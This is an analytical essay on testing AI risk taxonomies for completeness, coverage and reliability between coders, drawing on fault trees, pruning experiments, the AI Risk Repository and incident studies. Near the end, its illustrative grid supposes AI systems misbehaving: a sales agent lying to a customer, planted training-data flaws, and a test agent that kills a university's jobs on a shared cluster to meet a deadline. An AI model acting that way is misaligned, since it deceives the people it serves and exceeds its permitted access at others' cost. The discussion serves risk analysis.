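Engineers usually need to know what is in a fault tree's branches. The tree puts the accident they want to avoid, which Rausand (2005) calls the top event, above the component failures that could cause it. According to Andrews and Lunt's *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, the analysis can produce a list of the smallest combinations of component failures that would cause the accident, and the accident's probability or frequency.

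Suppose that the top event is a hospital ward losing power. This happens if the grid fails and the backup generator also fails. The generator fails if its tank is empty or its switch sticks. There are two smallest combinations, a grid failure with an empty tank and a grid failure with a stuck switch. Now suppose that on any given day the chance of a grid failure is 1%, of an empty tank 2% and of a stuck switch 3%, and that these are independent. The generator's chance of failing is

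1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 0.0494,

and the chance that the ward loses power is 0.01 × 0.0494, or about 0.05%.

Then somebody notices that the grid connection and the generator are both in the basement. If the daily chance of a flood that destroys both is 0.1%, the chance of losing power is about 0.15%, three times the original figure. The original arithmetic was correct, but it relied on the mistaken claim that a generator can fail in only two ways. An engineer had to check that claim by inspecting the building, because no rule of logic could have supported it.

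Someone building a logical tree can therefore prove it is complete without knowing anything about the system. Every power cut, for example, either involved a generator failure or didn't. But an engineer needs to know the system to claim that a fault tree lists every cause of generator failure. This knowledge is harder to get, but the hospital can use it to decide to move the generator upstairs.

Some industries have used fault trees for decades. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a handbook in 1981 that engineers in many other fields adopted, and NASA used fault trees more after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An AI developer would have a harder time building one, because nobody has a parts list for a large neural network that shows how each part can fail. The lower branches of the tree would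 depend much more on guesswork.

### A probability for "other"

In the 1970s, critics of nuclear power raised the problem of unlisted causes against the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. They argued that the list of things that could go wrong is infinite and every analysis is finite, so no amount of care would justify trusting the result. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) tried to answer them in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*.

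Kaplan and Garrick defined a risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. For N scenarios, they wrote the risk as a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i from 1 to N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. They noted that each scenario is really a category, since "pipe break" includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, and that the categories should be mutually exclusive. To make the list complete, they added one more category, "other", for every scenario that the analysts hadn't thought of.

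Kaplan and Garrick admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but argued that it replaces a vague worry with a question people can try to answer, which is how much probability "other" should have. By probability they meant a degree of confidence based on the available evidence, which doesn't have to come from repeated trials. Some evidence is always available, because no scenario in "other" has happened yet. If one had, the analysts would have listed it. Kaplan and Garrick proposed using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much this should change the probability of "other".

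Suppose that unlisted accidents happen at a constant average rate φ, so the chance of none in T years is e^(−φT). An analyst at first thinks it equally likely that the rate is one per 100 reactor-years or one per 10,000. After 500 reactor-years without such an accident, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 0.7%. But if the two possible rates are one per 1,000 and one per 100,000, the same record lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 38%. A clean record is strong evidence against frequent surprises but much weaker evidence against rare ones. This seriously limits what can be learned about rare catastrophes, especially if the technology changes so quickly that old records describe different systems.

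Whenever an unlisted accident happens, analysts give it its own category, so "other" again contains only things that have never happened. An industry could have a surprise every year and still report that nothing in its current "other" category had ever occurred. Analysts can avoid this by freezing the list on a certain date and counting later accidents that weren't on it.

Kaplan and Garrick's triplets require a level of damage as well as a probability. Their framework lets analysts express uncertainty about damage as a probability curve, but they explain only how to estimate the frequency of "other" scenarios, not their severity. For unknown events, severity may be harder to estimate than frequency.

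Kaplan and Garrick also replied to the critics that an incomplete list of scenarios can't be a reason to reject nuclear reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. They are right that nobody can escape the problem by choosing another option. However, the probability assigned to "other" can differ between options. By their own method, it should be lower for a technology with a long clean record than for a new one, and this can be a reason to prefer the familiar technology.

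Two decades later, Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, pointed out that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. Adding "other" makes each set complete, but it doesn't make them equally informative. One team may have identified a scenario that another has unknowingly left in "other".

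### What people miss in a pruned tree

Adding an "other" category helps only if people remember how much it might contain. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees*, using trees that showed why a car might fail to start. They described the work again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

The researchers divided college students into three groups. One group saw a full tree with six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. The other two groups saw pruned trees. One tree lacked the branches for starting, ignition and mischief, and the other lacked those for the battery, fuel and other engine problems. Each of the three trees also had a branch called "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't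 cover every possibility. The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimate how many delays each branch caused.

The students who saw the full tree attributed 0.078 of delays, or about 8 in 100, to "all other problems" and a combined 0.390 to starting, ignition and mischief. Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have attributed 0.078 + 0.390 = 0.468, or about 47 in 100, to "all other problems". Their estimate was only about twice the original 8. They assigned more than three-quarters of the missing delays to the battery, fuel and other engine problems, which seemed much more important to them than to the students with the full tree.

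The experiment compared estimates with those of the full-tree group, not with repair records, so it can't show which group was closer to the truth. Naming the ignition system may have led people to overrate it. But the groups were answering the same question about the same cars, so their answers should not have depended so heavily on which causes the researchers chose to draw. Slovic and colleagues report that in a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

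The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches. Other work suggests knowledge helps somewhat. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing. Experts also struggle without a misleading tree in front of them. In *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, Mehle asked experts and novices to come up with possible causes of car trouble themselves. Both groups had difficulty producing complete sets and were overconfident in the ones they produced.

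The pruning effect has at least three possible explanations. One is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come to mind easily. Someone who sees no ignition branch may not think of the ignition. Another is ambiguity, since a person may think of a corroded cable but file it under "battery", although the full tree would have put it under "starting system". A third is that people may trust the tree. If they assume that a competent author would have included every major cause, a low estimate for "other" is a reasonable inference.

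In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo repeated the experiment with managers and found that generating extra causes reduced the error. This fits availability well, because people who have just thought of a cause can no longer overlook it. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested the explanations separately. They measured availability by which causes people came up with, and ambiguity by how people sorted causes into branches. To test trust, they varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They found that availability was the broad problem, and that ambiguity added to it wherever the causes or branches were unclear. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimate of "other" to credibility. This makes it hard to maintain the charitable explanation that people sensibly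 defer to whoever made the tree.

### Making gaps visible

These experiments concerned ordinary faults that most people could have named if prompted. They don't show how people judge unprecedented catastrophes, but people are unlikely to be better at noticing missing causes that nobody has experienced. The builder of an AI risk taxonomy should therefore assume that an "other" category and a printed warning, both of which the students had, will not be enough to make readers think about what is missing.

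The experiment with managers suggests that it is better to have reviewers write down their own causes before they see the taxonomy. The builder can then check which of those causes fit only under "other". The builder can also repeat the pruning experiment on a draft by giving half of the reviewers a version with one important category missing and asking everyone to divide 100 imagined incidents among the categories. If the reviewers with the shorter version put hardly any more incidents under "other" than the rest do, that is evidence that this audience would not notice a real gap either.

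Gaps can be even harder to see in a logically exhaustive tree than in a pruned one, because the exhaustive tree may have no "other" category. In Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, a pathway to accidental extinction that nobody has imagined already belongs under "unintentional". A reader who sees a familiar label and one detailed story may assume the category is understood and judge its likelihood by how plausible that story seems. Several dissimilar examples in each category would reduce this risk. It would also help if authors said how they looked for examples and where they found few.

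Splitting a category can also make it seem more important. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch of the fault tree more important when it appeared as two branches, although adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects. A taxonomy with five categories for misuse and one for accidents may therefore make misuse look like the greater danger, even if the builder split it only because each kind of misuse needs a different test. A builder who wants to set priorities with such a taxonomy should ask people to estimate the risk of misuse both as a whole and in parts, and compare the answers.

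## Testing the categories on users, other lists and recorded incidents

A taxonomy can pass a logical check and still have categories that don't match the risks other people have named, or that only its builder can use. Reviewers usually test coverage first, by counting how many risks on a reference list fit a category. The result depends heavily on who wrote the list and how.

### How the AI Risk Repository measures coverage

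The largest such list is in the AI Risk Repository, most recently described in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for documents that classify the risks of AI in general. Together with citations and expert suggestions, this gave them 17,288 records. A machine-learning tool put the most promising records first, and the reviewers stopped after 7,945, when it no longer turned up relevant ones. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 31 by December 2025, bringing the total to 74. From these they extracted 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk, keeping the original wording where possible.

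To sort the risks, they chose an existing taxonomy, tried to place the risks in it, and changed it when any didn't fit. They repeated this until every relevant risk fit. They went through the whole process twice because some documents explain how risks arise and others describe the resulting harm.

The causal taxonomy is adapted from one by Roman Yampolskiy and classifies risks by which entity caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy is adapted from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. It has seven domains, such as "misinformation" and "privacy & security", divided into 24 subdomains. The seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", covers risks that did not fit into Weidinger's six areas.

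Slattery and colleagues placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%) in the domain taxonomy and 1,480 (86%) in the causal one. Most of the unplaced entries lacked detail or weren't risks, such as one that read only "Governance - Regulation". Slattery and colleagues revised the categories until they fitted this list, so the percentages are not evidence that the taxonomies are complete. A fair test would need risks that weren't used in the revisions.

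On average, a document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. More than three-quarters include something about system safety. Only 7% include multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, for example if two companies' pricing systems learn to keep prices high together. Only two documents (3%) include AI welfare, the possibility of people wronging an AI system that has interests of its own. Of the classified risks, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it.

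A low score isn't necessarily a fault. Thirteen of the documents concern only large language models, so their authors had little reason to discuss warehouse robots. The average also depends on how finely the subdomains divide the field. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" is one subdomain, and splitting it in two would change the scores even though the documents stayed the same. A low percentage also doesn't show that a risk is important and neglected. Most authors may have left out AI welfare because they had never thought of it or because they considered it unlikely.

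### What pooled lists can't show

Suppose two teams independently list AI risks. One finds 60 and the other 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's risks. If it was equally likely to find any risk, it found about half of all the risks there are, so the total is about 100. In general,

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared items. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. The two lists together contain 80 different risks, so about 20 are missing from both.

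Now suppose the second team had borrowed from the first team's list, so that 45 risks appear on both. The formula gives a total of about 67, and the lists together contain 65. Only about two risks seem to be missing, because the borrowing increased the overlap.

AI risk taxonomies draw heavily on one another. The Repository's domain taxonomy descends from Weidinger's. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorts incidents using a list of harms drawn from two sources, one of which is Weidinger's taxonomy. Li and colleagues also used the Repository's causal taxonomy to think of ways that AI systems fail. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records that the Repository added Li and colleagues' taxonomy to its own pool in December 2025. Treating these taxonomies as independent support for a category would therefore count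 some of Weidinger's choices several times.

Borrowing from an earlier taxonomy can also carry over its flaws. The Repository's causal taxonomy assigns each risk a single entity and a single intent, which is close to the assumption that Critch and Russell criticised in Yampolskiy's taxonomy.

The search also favoured related documents. Of the first 43, only 21 came from the databases, while 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts, some of whom had written documents already in the pool. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that weren't in English or that covered a single industry, so a risk that appears only in a Brazilian hospital's report on dosing software would be missing.

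A reviewer can use pooled lists to show that a taxonomy omits a risk somebody has named, but not to show that it is complete, because even independent lists would all lack a risk that nobody had thought of.

### Comparing lists with recorded harm

Incidents can reveal risks that no researcher anticipated. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the warnings in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with two other sources. These were an earlier version of the Repository, with 967 risks, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms drawn from media reports, which then held 869 incidents. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the warnings and incidents into the Repository's seven domains, and kept the existing human labels for the Repository's risks.

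| Domain | Warnings in model cards | Risks in the Repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the other warnings concerned discrimination and toxicity (44%, against 27% of incidents) or system safety (37%, against 24%). Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. On malicious use, the evidence is strong for developers but weak for researchers, whose 17% is not far below the 22% of incidents.

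These shares also don't measure coverage. The Repository has a domain for malicious use, so a deepfake scam fits there even if the domain has few entries. A single entry such as "voice-cloning fraud" could cover a thousand incidents, while ten entries about governance might cover none. The table is better evidence of what each group writes about than of gaps in the categories.

Each source has a different bias. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, 52,983 kept the default template, and 96% of all risk sections were exact copies of others. Rao and colleagues included copied warnings in the comparison, so the first column shows how often a warning appears, not how many developers thought of it. The Repository reflects the interests of people who write general frameworks. The incident database depends on what journalists notice, and they are more likely to cover a fake video of a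 politician than a gradual loss of skill.

Rao and colleagues also sorted the warnings with a version of Weidinger's taxonomy, which has no category for a model's own failures. They put risks that fit nowhere else under "representation and toxicity", which ended up with more than 62% of the total. Looking only for unclassified items would have missed this gap, so a reviewer should also check any category that is suspiciously full.

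Li and colleagues instead used incidents to revise the categories. They took 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. They combined Weidinger's list of harms with that of Abercrombie and colleagues, then looked for incidents that didn't fit. They found one new kind of harm, which they called "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines had closed their online submission forms because AI-written stories overwhelmed the editors. The final taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories.

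The single addition suggests that the two earlier lists together already covered almost every kind of harm recorded in these databases. The list of causes had a much larger gap. Li and colleagues started from an existing taxonomy of engineering failures in AI and had to add failures that came from how people used the systems. One of these, malicious use, was the most common cause, with 198 incidents.

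Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to record harms that build up over years, such as a decline in critical thinking. Li and colleagues add that the press may over-report deepfakes, while companies have little reason to publicise faults they find during development. When a report didn't say whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed the advice was wrong. Their totals therefore include some harms that may not have happened.

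An earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents by Velázquez and colleagues found that most harms were not malicious and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues found the opposite and attribute the difference to generative AI. They may be right, but some of the difference could come from how the incidents were classified, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models and Li and colleagues did it by hand.

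Shares of incidents also depend on what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family. Recording one per family would greatly increase the share of discrimination in the database, although the harm would be the same.

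### Hiding the categories

A reviewer can also test coverage by having a coder invent labels without seeing the categories. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, did this to test their ten categories of AI risk, which include cybersecurity, workforce impacts and national security. They gave a language model 100 passages about AI risk from the annual reports of UK listed companies and had it come up with its own labels.

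The model labelled 96 of the passages and produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates such as "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk". Jaworski and Sutton merged these by hand into eight themes. Six themes each matched one of their ten categories, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were each close to one. They concluded that the categories omit no major theme in the sample.

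This is a good test, but a sample of 96 passages can easily miss a rare risk. If a theme occurs in 3% of passages, the chance of missing it in 96 independent passages is 0.97⁹⁶, or about 5%. For a theme that occurs in 1%, the chance is about 38%. The real chances are probably higher, because these passages came from only 15 companies, all large, and so weren't independent. Also, the people who merged the labels already had ten categories in mind.

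Four of the ten categories didn't appear among the eight themes: operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact and national security. The last two are rare, so chance could explain their absence. But chance can't plausibly explain the absence of operational and technical failures, which appeared in 24% of all the 2025 reports, and nearly 60% of those that mentioned AI risk, when Jaworski and Sutton used their fixed categories. More likely, these failures ended up under other headings, perhaps data governance or model ethics, during the free labelling or the merging. If so, the test suggests that the ten categories cover every theme but that another coder would draw the boundaries differently.

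Companies' annual reports are a poor source of evidence about actual harm. Only seven of the 9,821 reports contained a passage the model tagged as describing a past AI incident, and a manual check confirmed four of them. Directors write for shareholders and regulators, and describing a specific failure may expose the company to legal claims. Testing a taxonomy against annual reports therefore shows how well it covers the worries that companies choose to disclose.

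### Twenty-six workers and three taxonomies

Coverage doesn't show whether people can use the categories. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tested both coverage and usability for workplace AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with some independence. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and asked it for up to five risks per task, which produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of 450 scenarios from their own occupations, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5.

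The researchers added 222 recorded workplace incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with live agents. They then tried to place everything in the taxonomy by Li and colleagues, and added categories for what didn't fit. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. The largest is "erroneous actions", such as misreading data or giving bad advice, with 30.6% of the generated scenarios. The second largest is "capability erosion", in which workers lose skills or stop checking the agent's work, with 21.3%.

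One category, "geopolitical and security risks", came only from the 233 real cases. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in it. The model had started from individual job tasks, and a task description such as "diagnose acute conditions" is unlikely to lead to a scenario about foreign governments. However, the generated scenarios included many examples of gradual skill loss, which incident databases tend to miss. La Malfa and colleagues warn that the percentages describe their collection of scenarios, not how often these harms occur at work.

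They next compared their 15 categories with ten other classifications, including Critch and Russell's and the Repository's, and recorded a full match, a partial match or none. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes. None fully covered "operational failures", which eight omitted entirely, or "strategic failures", which seven omitted entirely. This is useful evidence that general taxonomies omit risks that matter to employers. However, the comparison started from the new taxonomy's categories, so it could show what the other ten lacked but not what the new one lacked. A fair comparison would also look for each of the other ten's categories among the 15.

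In the last test, 26 workers from software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance each received five cases, a mix of generated scenarios and real incidents that had not been used to build the taxonomy. They sorted each case three times, using the new taxonomy, the one by Li and colleagues, and the Repository's domain taxonomy. The order was random and the labels were neutral, so the workers couldn't tell which taxonomy the researchers had made. They could also answer "no good fit".

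With the Repository's taxonomy, 52% of the placements went into one domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations". A family doctor gave the example of prescribing the wrong drug, where the Repository's category emphasised the technical failure and the new taxonomy captured the danger to the patient. A hospital that used only the Repository's seven domains might file a wrong prescription and a crashed booking system under the same domain.

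All three taxonomies had a classification success rate above 96%, and the best and worst differed by only two cases out of 130. These similar rates hide differences in the taxonomies' quality. The "no good fit" option didn't reveal those differences, because a category that is broad enough always fits.

A large share of the cases may really have belonged in the Repository's system failures domain, because many concerned agents that made mistakes. The domain has six subdomains, and some of them separate quite different problems, such as a model that is unreliable and one that pursues its own goals. But the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" would still cover both the wrong prescription and the crashed booking system. The Repository is meant to be a common reference for all of AI, and its breadth suits that purpose better than it suits an employer's risk register.

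The evidence that the new taxonomy is easier to use is much weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, workers gave it an average of 5.75 for ease of use, against 5.46 for the one by Li and colleagues. La Malfa and colleagues report a t statistic of 2.23 with 129 degrees of freedom, which is just large enough to count as statistically significant. But this treats the 130 pairs of ratings as if they came from 130 people, when each of the 26 workers supplied five. If one person's answers resemble each other with a correlation ρ, the statistic shrinks by a factor of

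√(1 + (5 − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, t falls to about 1.66, below the usual threshold of about 2. Some correlation is likely, because people who like a taxonomy the first time probably still like it the fifth time.

Workers rated the new taxonomy above the other in 54 comparisons and below it in 30, with 46 ties. The reported preference of 64% excludes the ties, and including them lowers it to 42%. La Malfa and colleagues left the Repository out of this comparison because they thought the broad category made it look easier to use than it was. The concern is reasonable, but they could have published the Repository's result with that warning. They were also testing their own taxonomy on the kind of risk they had built it for.

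They also compared the categories' definitions and found very little overlap in wording and limited overlap in meaning. This doesn't show that people can tell the categories apart in practice. For example, "accident" and "misuse" have quite different definitions, but the pharmacy incident fits both.

### Agreement beyond chance

The most direct way to test whether people can use a taxonomy is to have two people sort the same cases separately. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but a broad category inflates it. Two people who put nearly everything under "system failures" will agree on most cases, even if neither has read them.

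Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *SoK* (2026), a paper on responses to cybersecurity incidents, explains, it compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

The numerator is how much the two coders' agreement exceeded the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

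Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "accident" and "misuse" and agree on 80. Each puts 70% of the incidents under "accident". If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "accident" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "misuse" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so P_e is 0.58. Kappa is therefore

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

The coders achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance.

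Now suppose that each coder puts 90 of the 100 incidents under "accident" and they still agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. All 80 agreements are on "accident". Each coder labelled ten incidents "misuse", but they didn't agree on any of them, so the taxonomy failed if its purpose was to identify misuse.

Kappa measures consistency, so two coders who share a misunderstanding can score 1. It also assumes that each case gets one label. When a case can have several, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder chooses "cybersecurity" and "reputation" and the other chooses "cybersecurity", "regulation" and "workforce", they share one label out of four, which gives 0.25.

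### What coders have reported

The Repository's taxonomies have not had a full test of this kind. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks. They report that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records when deciding which articles to include in the review, but this doesn't measure agreement on how to sort risks.

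The closest thing to an outside test is Rao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o chose the same domain as the human coders for 83% of the Repository's risks. One disagreement concerned an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators didn't intend. The Repository puts this under system safety, while GPT-4o chose malicious use. Rao and colleagues say that such cases aren't necessarily errors, because the domains overlap. But if both answers are right, the taxonomy still has a problem, because two companies could sort the same risks correctly and report different totals. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the "single most relevant" domain, which leaves the choice to the coder. Critch and Tsimerman's rule of taking the earliest category that fits is cruder but easier to apply consistently.

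Annotators agree less when there are many categories and a passage can belong to several. Jaworski and Sutton compared their language model's labels with those of a human. The average Jaccard index was 0.73 for the type of passage, such as whether it described a risk or a use of AI, but only 0.33 for the ten categories of risk. They think much of the gap arose because the model found valid labels the human had missed. With only one human annotator, they couldn't tell how closely two people would have agreed.

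Studies of incidents report higher agreement, but from small samples. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a 2025 study, engineers sorted 156 failures of an AI service into four root causes, such as infrastructure or model configuration. When the researchers relabelled 31 of these, the labels agreed in about 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.89. The conditions were unusually favourable because the coders had a written rulebook, which the team had revised after a trial, and they had to decide which part of a system had broken, which is much easier than deciding whether a manager's neglect counts as misuse.

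*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for a six-class taxonomy. The author and one other annotator agreed on all 20 incidents, which the paper calls strong evidence that the classes are clear. But two people who agree on 86% of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with a fair amount of disagreement. The other annotator also marked four incidents as ambiguous. Two of these could be classified either by the model's invention of false legal information or by the liability that followed. Both people happened to classify them by the consequence. A written rule would make that choice depend less on who classifies the incidents.

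Expertise also affects how people apply the categories. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, a 2024 taxonomy of AI security incidents, had three of its creators label five incidents. They disagreed most about the type of harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. This suggests that a taxonomy that works for its creators can still fail for the people who have to file reports.

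Some disagreement between coders comes from missing facts, which better definitions can't supply. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) addresses this by having experts mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents from the AI Incident Database, slightly more than half of the labels were "potential", because news reports seldom explain what went wrong inside a system. Without that distinction, two coders who guessed different causes would appear to disagree about what the categories mean.

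Coders often settle their differences by discussion, as Li and colleagues did. This can improve the final dataset, but it guarantees full agreement, so the result doesn't show how consistently another team would apply the categories. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, follows a better procedure. It measures agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents, using the labels coders chose before they reached a consensus.

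A sample of that size is practical for most builders. If two coders agree on 80% of 150 cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 18 for 20 cases. The coders should have had no part in building the taxonomy, and they should have separate answers for "no category fits", "several fit" and "the report has too little information". Many "no category fits" answers point to a missing category, and many "several fit" answers suggest the taxonomy needs a rule for which category takes priority. If most answers are "the report has too little information", the builder needs better incident reports, and rewriting the definitions won't help.

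## Testing whether a taxonomy reveals overlooked risks

Two people can agree on how to classify every known risk and still both overlook an unknown one. A reviewer therefore needs to test separately whether a taxonomy helps people notice overlooked risks, and to define what counts as "new" for that test.

### What counts as a new risk

A risk is new if it is absent from a stated baseline, plausible to independent judges, and not a rewording of something in the baseline. Suppose a hospital's baseline is its own risk register, which already includes "the dosing assistant recommends too much of a drug". "Patients get overdoses because of the AI" is not new because it rewords that entry. Most judges would reject "the assistant secretly sells the hospital's buildings" as implausible. "Nurses stop checking doses because the assistant is usually right" meets all three conditions if nothing like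 it is on the register.

That risk is new to the hospital but not to the field, because published taxonomies already include overreliance on AI. Sometimes a risk isn't new to the user either. It may have been in row 60 of the register for years, and the staff took it seriously only when a taxonomy gave it its own heading. In that case the taxonomy drew attention to a known risk, which may be valuable, but didn't identify a new one.

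Critch and Russell's phrase "reveals new risks" could cover all of these cases, but each case needs different evidence. Showing that a risk is new to the whole field requires a broad baseline, such as the AI Risk Repository and the main incident databases as they stood on a fixed date. If the claim is only that the risk is new to the taxonomy's users, the baseline can be the list they wrote before they saw the taxonomy.

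Judges' ratings of how novel a risk seems are a poor substitute for a baseline. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had language models play people with a stake in a companion chatbot, such as a parent or a policy maker, and pass risks to one another. Among the risks highlighted in the paper, the one with the highest novelty score was the simulated parent's concern that a child would rely on the chatbot and fail to develop real relationships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier literature documents this harm.

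Their scoring method also gave no credit for risks that the 45 AI practitioners in their workshops hadn't named. They started from the 244 risks the practitioners had named, and evaluated the systems on the 108 that matched something a system had generated. The network scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than a single language model, on a five-point scale. This suggests that it was better at reproducing the less obvious risks on the practitioners' list, but doesn't show that it could add to the list.

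### Finding gaps by crossing questions

A taxonomy can help people find a new risk by combining categories they had not considered together. The Repository's causal taxonomy classifies risks by entity, intent and timing. Each has two definite categories, so without the "other" categories there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The examples in this table are invented, and one cell is empty.

| Who acts | Intentional? | Before or after deployment | Example |
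|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | Before | An employee plants a hidden flaw in the training data |
| Human | No | Before | A contractor mislabels the scans used to train a diagnostic tool |
| Human | Yes | After | A fraudster clones a voice |
| Human | No | After | A nurse relies on a translation tool that handles medical terms badly |
| AI | Yes | Before | ? |
| AI | No | Before | A system under test emails real customers by mistake |
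| AI | Yes | After | A sales agent lies to a customer to close a deal |
| AI | No | After | A self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian |

Few of the risks that Slattery and colleagues classified arise before deployment, so the four combinations with that timing are sparse, and one is empty. A risk that fits the empty combination would involve an AI system intentionally causing harm before its release. The system wouldn't need to be malicious, because Slattery and colleagues count an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal.

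An undeployed AI system can cause harm only if it has a way to affect someone. Suppose a company tests an unreleased agent on a computing cluster it shares with a university. An engineer tells the agent to finish a job by morning. The agent works out that it needs more memory and that stopping the university's programs would free some but erase a month of unsaved results. It stops them. The harm is intentional in the Repository's sense, and it happens without the company ever deploying the agent.

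The grid prompted the question, but thinking of the shared cluster took some knowledge of how companies test software. The reviewer would still have to check whether the baseline already describes the same risk.

A combination may be empty because it is impossible or because people filed its risks elsewhere, not because they overlooked a risk. For instance, a coder who isn't sure whether an AI system can intend anything might choose "other" for every such case. The grid would then have a gap because people disagree about what "intend" means.

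### Why Mendeleev's gaps worked

The periodic table is the most famous successful use of empty places. In 1869 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements mainly by atomic weight, so that elements with similar chemistry formed families. He left gaps where no known element fitted, and in 1871 he used the neighbouring elements to predict what would fill three of them. For the gap next to aluminium in its family, he predicted a metal with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre.

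Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium in 1875. Its atomic weight is 69.7. He first measured its density as 4.7, and Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure. A purer sample gave 5.9.

This worked because the order of the elements follows a real structure, which physicists later explained by the charge of the nucleus and the arrangement of electrons. An element's neighbours therefore carry information about it. Now sort AI incidents by whether the day of the month was prime, whether the company's name begins with a vowel, and whether the incident happened at a weekend. This grid also has eight combinations. If ten incidents fell into them at random with equal chances, the average number of empty combinations would be

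8 × (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 2.1.

Someone could fill these gaps by waiting for more incidents, but the neighbours would tell them nothing about what those incidents would be like.

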